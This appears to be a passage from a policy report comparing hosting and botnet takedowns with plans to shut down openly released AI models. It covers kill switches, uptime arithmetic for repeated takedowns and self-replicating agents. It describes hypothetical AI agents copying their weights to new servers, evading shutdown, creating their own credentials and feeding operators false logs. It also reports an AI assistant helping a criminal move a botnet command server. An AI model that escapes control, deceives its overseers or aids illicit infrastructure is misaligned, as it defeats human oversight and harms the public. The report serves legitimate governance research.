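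If takedowns made hosting much more expensive to provide, prices should rise afterwards. Reming charged $80 for one domain name and advertised better reliability than earlier services at the same price. One seller's advertisement is not enough to show whether prices rose, especially since a newcomer might sell at a loss to win customers. A test would need prices from many hosts before and after each operation. MaxiDed's database holds the prices of more than 56,000 packages over seven years, but they come from a single shop and end on the day police closed it.

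## What the record implies for stopping AI on small providers

No one can shut down an openly released AI model from a single place, because anyone can copy its published weights, the numbers that training produces. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

No published study appears to test plans for stopping AI against the history of hosting takedowns, so the comparison below is an inference. Writers on AI have described what a shutdown would need, and the hosting cases show what happened when companies, courts and police tried something similar.

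### Published plans for a shutdown

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models because they could not reliably stop people from running them afterwards. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and a government can find and inspect data centres of that size. Running the finished model takes only a few GPUs, so governments would have to monitor very small sites to control its use. Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem either, because training leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and a government has no accepted way to prove to a rival that it has destroyed them all.

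Other proposals for a halt also concentrate on training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) designs a "Compute Pause Button" to block training runs above a set size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds tracking of new chips and monitoring to distinguish training from running existing models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which Barnett co-wrote, includes a plan for leaders who act only after serious harm. The plan would exempt consumer computers unless sufficiently advanced models had already spread or dangerous work needed very little computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how an "Off Switch" would work in that situation as an open question.

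Legislators have mostly focused on developers. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require the makers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A developer can halt a model on its own servers, but not copies running from weights that strangers have downloaded. A California proposal goes further and would let the state order a shutdown that stays in force while the company appeals. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the state's own study describes disabling models already on independent servers as difficult. Britain's government rejected a kill-switch amendment, arguing that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*,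 an opinion piece by an employee of a software company.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, come closest to the hosting cases. They set out a ladder of six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control:

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developer or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or people watch too little |
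| Voluntary disconnection and cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on other people's machines |
| Shutdown of the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is out of reach |
| Compelled network disconnection | Network suppliers, internet exchanges | One missed connection is enough |
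| Power cut | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or machines abroad |

The fourth and fifth steps have been tried on rogue hosts. Colgan and colleagues are pessimistic about the fifth because an order would have to reach many private companies. That concern is fair for a large data centre, but McColo had only two upstream providers and WorkTitans had one. If small AI providers buy their connections in the same way, cutting off any one of them should be fairly easy. The hosting cases suggest that it would be harder to stop the AI from moving to another provider.

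### What a cut removes and what the operator keeps

In a botnet, the infected computers did almost all the work and the command server directed them. A server that runs an AI model does the computing for every request, so cutting it off removes the operator's computing capacity as well as their control. To restore that capacity, the operator has to find and pay for an equal number of GPUs elsewhere.

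An AI service is easier to disrupt than a botnet in one respect, because it may have to replace far more hardware. Suppose a company runs 50 copies of a model on eight GPUs each (the numbers are invented) and rents all 400 GPUs from one provider. If it loses them, it needs 400 more to restore normal service. A botnet operator needed only one cheap server, whether he had 1,000 bots or 500,000. This difference disappears when a user needs only one copy of the model, since eight GPUs are far easier to find than 400.

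The operator's other losses would be smaller than a spammer's. The need to regain or replace bots most slowed the recovery after McColo's disconnection, and an AI service has no bots to lose. Its operator needs the public weights, some ordinary software and a list of customers.

The time needed to copy a large model is not a major obstacle to moving it. One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2 hours 13 minutes to transfer over a steady connection of one gigabit per second, or about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. An operator who already keeps a copy with a second provider doesn't need to wait for this transfer.

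### How users find the new address

The yearly domain blocks worked so well against Avalanche's customers because their bots could contact their operator only at domains generated by the bots' code. Human customers can learn a new address from a chat channel, a forum or a friend, and no algorithm can list all the places they will look.

The booters that returned after the 2022 seizures had lost most of their visitors, but other sellers took over the trade. Customers of an AI service could switch even more easily, because an open model has the same weights wherever it runs and gives much the same answers from any provider, whereas botnets differ in size and quality.

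Automated programs are a partial exception. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, usually has the address of the model's server in its settings and stops working when that address stops responding. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may need to interrupt the links between agents and the machines running their models. Cutting off a server would stop an agent only until its owner entered another address, so the effect would last only for agents whose owners had abandoned them. Forgotten bots similarly kept sending messages to CyberBunker's old addresses.

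### Whether the host would comply

Unlike rogue hosts, most companies that sell access to AI models have offices, bank accounts and lawful customers. They would presumably obey a court order, though perhaps not an informal request to drop a legal product. Of all the differences from rogue hosting, this one would help a shutdown most. In the Avalanche operation, hosting companies took 221 servers offline after abuse notices, and police had to seize only 39. If small AI providers responded in the same proportion, notices would take 85% of the machines offline.

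A willing provider can also delete one model and leave everything else running, whereas the power cut at MIRhosting took at least dozens of hosting companies and VPN services offline. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) also distinguish narrow from broad interventions in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's CSET, noting that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre.

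Sending the letters leaves two problems. The first is that a company renting out bare GPU machines may not know what its customers do with them, unlike one that advertises a model by name. MaxiDed relied on its suppliers being similarly unaware. The second is that limits on computing power would not help such a provider much. A permitted model and a saved copy of a forbidden one look alike from outside, since both just answer requests. Barnett notes that a government would need either to detect forbidden uses or to verify that chips ran only approved models.

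The second problem is that a ban creates customers for providers that ignore it. Rogue hosting arose because ordinary hosts expelled criminals. Providers that tolerate a forbidden model could charge more for it, although, judging by MaxiDed's prices, the premium might be modest for most uses. After police closed CrazyRDP in late 2025, Spamhaus judged that other rogue hosts remained to fill the gap. It also saw significant increases in botnet command servers at three mainstream hosting companies, including ColoCrossing, where Alrwais and colleagues had opened a reseller account under a false name years earlier. However, Spamhaus thinks most of the remaining rogue hosts keep their machines in Western countries, where courts might act against them.

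### Acting further upstream

A shutdown of AI could target chip suppliers as well as a host's upstream providers. Spammers had no equivalent weak point, because their command servers were ordinary machines that any shop could sell and their bots were other people's computers. The most advanced AI chips come from very few factories, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, though Barnett warns that the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly. He recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and steer those buyers to remote access at large data centres, and that new chips work only if they can securely report their location.

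Some proposals go further. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt it by withholding its own key. This is closer to the Avalanche blocks than to a raid, because nobody would have to find each server first. Chips that need a regularly renewed key would stop at every provider, known or unknown, if the key were withheld.

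The method covers only chips built for it. Chips already sold and chips in countries outside the agreement would keep working. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of tracking methods, covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer GPUs and ordinary processors for later research. It also sets aside legal and commercial objections, which would be considerable if every small provider needed a foreign government's permission to keep its machines on. Chip controls would be most useful against models that need large specialised machines and would do little about a model that runs on a gaming computer.

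### The arithmetic of repeated takedowns

One cut is seldom the end of the matter, so it helps to ask what repeated cuts would achieve. Suppose a service runs for D days before someone cuts it off, needs R days to return on a new host, and then goes through the same cycle again. Each cycle lasts D + R days, and the service is available for D of them:

uptime = D / (D + R)

The values in this table are illustrations, not measurements. The last column is 365 divided by the length of the cycle.

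| Days running before each cut (D) | Days to return (R) | Uptime | Cuts needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 94% | 11 |
| 30 | 14 | 68% | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 122 |
| 1 | 14 | 7% | 24 |

Uptime depends only on the ratio of R, the time a service takes to return, to D, the time authorities take to find and cut its host. Halving D therefore lowers uptime as much as doubling R. Monthly cuts barely affect a service that returns in two days. To hold uptime to 5%, R has to be 19 times D. Authorities would then have about 18 hours to find and cut each new host if the service took 14 days to return, and about two and a half hours if it took two days.

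The booter domain seizures fit the top row. The two waves were 142 days apart, and the sites that came back took a median of about a day to return, so a typical returning site was online for more than 99% of that time. CyberBunker was an even worse case for the authorities, since it ran for six years in its German bunker with the same network suppliers.

Providers have been cut off faster, but only when defenders already knew where to look, as when Telia dropped McColo within hours of its return. Constant attention can also make returning harder, as it did for Troyak after a week of disconnections. R may therefore rise as D falls, at least for an operator who can be recognized by his name or address blocks.

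An AI service would be harder to spot. Spam reaches millions of mailboxes, including spam traps, and attacks show up on victims' networks, but a model answering questions over an encrypted connection leaves no such trace. Officials can find a seller who advertises to the public, but a group running a model for its own members doesn't need to advertise. Officials would also need time to act after detecting a service. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would have to establish before giving an order, including where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention and how to reach them. Emergency plans made beforehand could remove some of this delay. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend such plans in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, though their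 purpose is to limit the damage when AI systems fail.

The formula leaves out operators who give up. Only 25 of the 48 booters hit in December 2022 came back. If 52% had returned after each of five waves, about two would have been left. But every booter hit in the second wave came back, so repeated takedowns may not keep reducing the number of operators. Preparation can also make R zero, which keeps uptime at 100% however often the authorities act. Stark Industries had advance warning of sanctions and kept its old network up until the new one was ready.

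Holding 100 services to the 33% row would also take about 12,200 enforcement actions a year, or 33 a day, each against a newly found host. The CyberBunker case took about five years from investigation to raid. Orders to cooperative companies would take much less work than raids, so this pace looks unachievable mainly for hosts that resist.

### Less activity or none

Takedowns of spam hosts could succeed without ending spam. Disconnecting McColo prevented several weeks' worth of spam, by the estimates above, and nobody thought it a failure just because some spam continued. If governments worried about an open model mainly because fraudsters used it, they could judge success the same way. Fewer providers and frequent interruptions would put off casual users, who are probably the majority.

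Barnett is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe, or that could help people build one that does. For those, a single copy in the wrong hands may be enough. The difference is easy to underestimate, because keeping every provider mostly offline does not keep the model mostly unavailable. Let k providers each be online a fraction u of the time, independently of one another. All of them are offline with probability (1 − u)^k, so

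probability that at least one is online = 1 − (1 − u)^k

In the bottom row of the table, the authorities find each host within a day and each host needs two weeks to return, so a single provider is online 7% of the time. With ten such providers, at least one is online half the time, and with 50, at least one is online 97% of the time. If each provider were online a third of the time, ten would keep the model available 98% of the time.

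The formula's weak assumption is independence, which would fail if authorities struck every provider on the same day. The model would then be unavailable until the first provider returned. Half of the booters that returned did so in less than 19 hours. If even one provider were beyond the authorities' reach, the model would stay available. The formula also ignores private users, who may never connect to any provider.

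The takedown record supports Barnett's argument for acting before release, at least for models whose spread governments could not accept. Hosting data can't show how many models are that dangerous, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that broad limits on development would also give up its benefits. For a model whose harm grows with the number of users, the same record is a reason to try takedowns.

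### When a model arranges its own hosting

In the takedowns so far, people moved the illicit activity to new hosts. Researchers also worry that an AI system could find machines and copy itself to them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including its weights, on other machines without human supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, discussed the possibility in 2024. In Barnett's summary, such a system might acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett adds that some of these systems could spread widely while still being far from capable of large-scale harm.

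Published evaluations test parts of this. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports a test of the whole process, from planning to a working copy. The system already had access to the target machine, and the researchers ran the test in virtual environments on their own server. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a more hostile setting in which an automatic process regularly removes running copies to free resources. This is the closest these evaluations come to repeated takedowns, but a routine process poses much less of a threat than an investigator who learns from each move.

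Neither test required the system to earn money, open an account with a wary provider or stay hidden from people looking for it, and these conditions determine R outside a laboratory. The results show that some systems can copy themselves, but they do not provide an estimate of how long a copy would survive once companies and police were looking for it.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who deliberately release self-copying agents from systems that copy themselves on their own initiative. The two might look alike to a host at first, but the difference would matter for a takedown. If a person is behind the copies, arresting that person may stop them. If no person is behind them, police would have nobody to arrest, deter or bargain with. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the American research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which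 participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need there too.

Speed is the other difference. In a case that Trend Micro documented, a criminal asked an AI assistant to move his botnet's command server, and the new server was running within six minutes. The bots then failed to connect because traffic was going to both the old and new machines. All of them had reconnected by 2 hours 40 minutes after the first instruction, which includes a break the criminal took. With R at 2 hours 40 minutes, the authorities would have about eight minutes to act if they were to hold uptime to 5%. This was a planned move of a small server while the old one still worked, so the time is closer to a minimum than to a typical one. A person also still had to shut down the old machine.

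Colgan and colleagues limit their whole analysis because, they write, cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They think a power cut could help in a middle case. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates credentials for itself and feeds the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted system, but the machines are in a known building. Even then, on-site backup power can keep a data centre running after it loses the grid, as it did in two recent events.

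A self-hosting AI agent would also have weaknesses that rogue hosting companies did not. Stark's owners had companies, address blocks and old business contacts. An agent would have to obtain GPUs from providers who mostly don't want it as a customer, and each additional copy would mean another bill and another chance of being noticed. These constraints would probably limit how large it grows more than whether it survives. If the agent stole computing power instead, the case would resemble a botnet, except that most home computers could not run a one-terabyte model.

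Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the worst incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI has fewer ways to attack. In this report's terms, that amounts to no longer trying to cut the AI's uptime and instead limiting what a running copy can do.

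### Cutting off the whole internet

If nobody could find the copies, governments might consider acting on the network as a whole. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines this option, assuming that an AI system has spread worldwide and threatens humanity. The methods it examines are hosting takedowns on a much larger scale.

One option is to extend upstream disconnection to everyone, with the largest networks, which carry traffic for the rest, all withdrawing their routes at once. That would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but a government would have to control almost all of these companies, and many are abroad. A second option is to extend domain seizure to everyone by shutting down the root servers at the top of the domain name system. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine have their headquarters in the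 United States. Other machines keep copies of the directory, so the effect would not be immediate, but most lookups would probably fail after about a day. A third option is to disconnect the exchange points where networks meet. There are over 1,000, although a small number carry most of the traffic.

Vermeer concludes that these measures would at best contain such a system. Removing it from the machines it already occupied would need another method, which people would have to organise without the internet. He also doubts that losing domain names would stop a capable AI, because it could use numeric addresses directly, as most of Rustock's bots did. The measures would also harm hospitals, banks and power grids. Vermeer thinks more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets.

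### Two numbers that are missing

The hosting cases cannot supply realistic values of R for a large AI model, because they concern web shops, command servers and databases, most of which fit on one rented machine. The one-terabyte size of the top open models sets a minimum copying time, but it can't be used to estimate how long an unwelcome customer needs to find suitable GPUs, pass a provider's checks and get a stable service running. A government could measure this cheaply by asking testers to set up a permitted model of that size with several unfamiliar providers, first openly and then after a notice had asked those providers to refuse it. The difference between the two times would show how much a refusal by lawful companies adds to R.

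The hosting cases also provide no evidence about spare GPU capacity, which limits how much of a service can return. In the invented example above, a company that lost 400 GPUs would return at full size only if other providers willing to serve it had 400 to spare. If they had 100, it could run 12 copies instead of 50. McColo's customers could always find another cheap server. Spare GPU capacity could change from month to month as companies buy more chips and demand for them rises.
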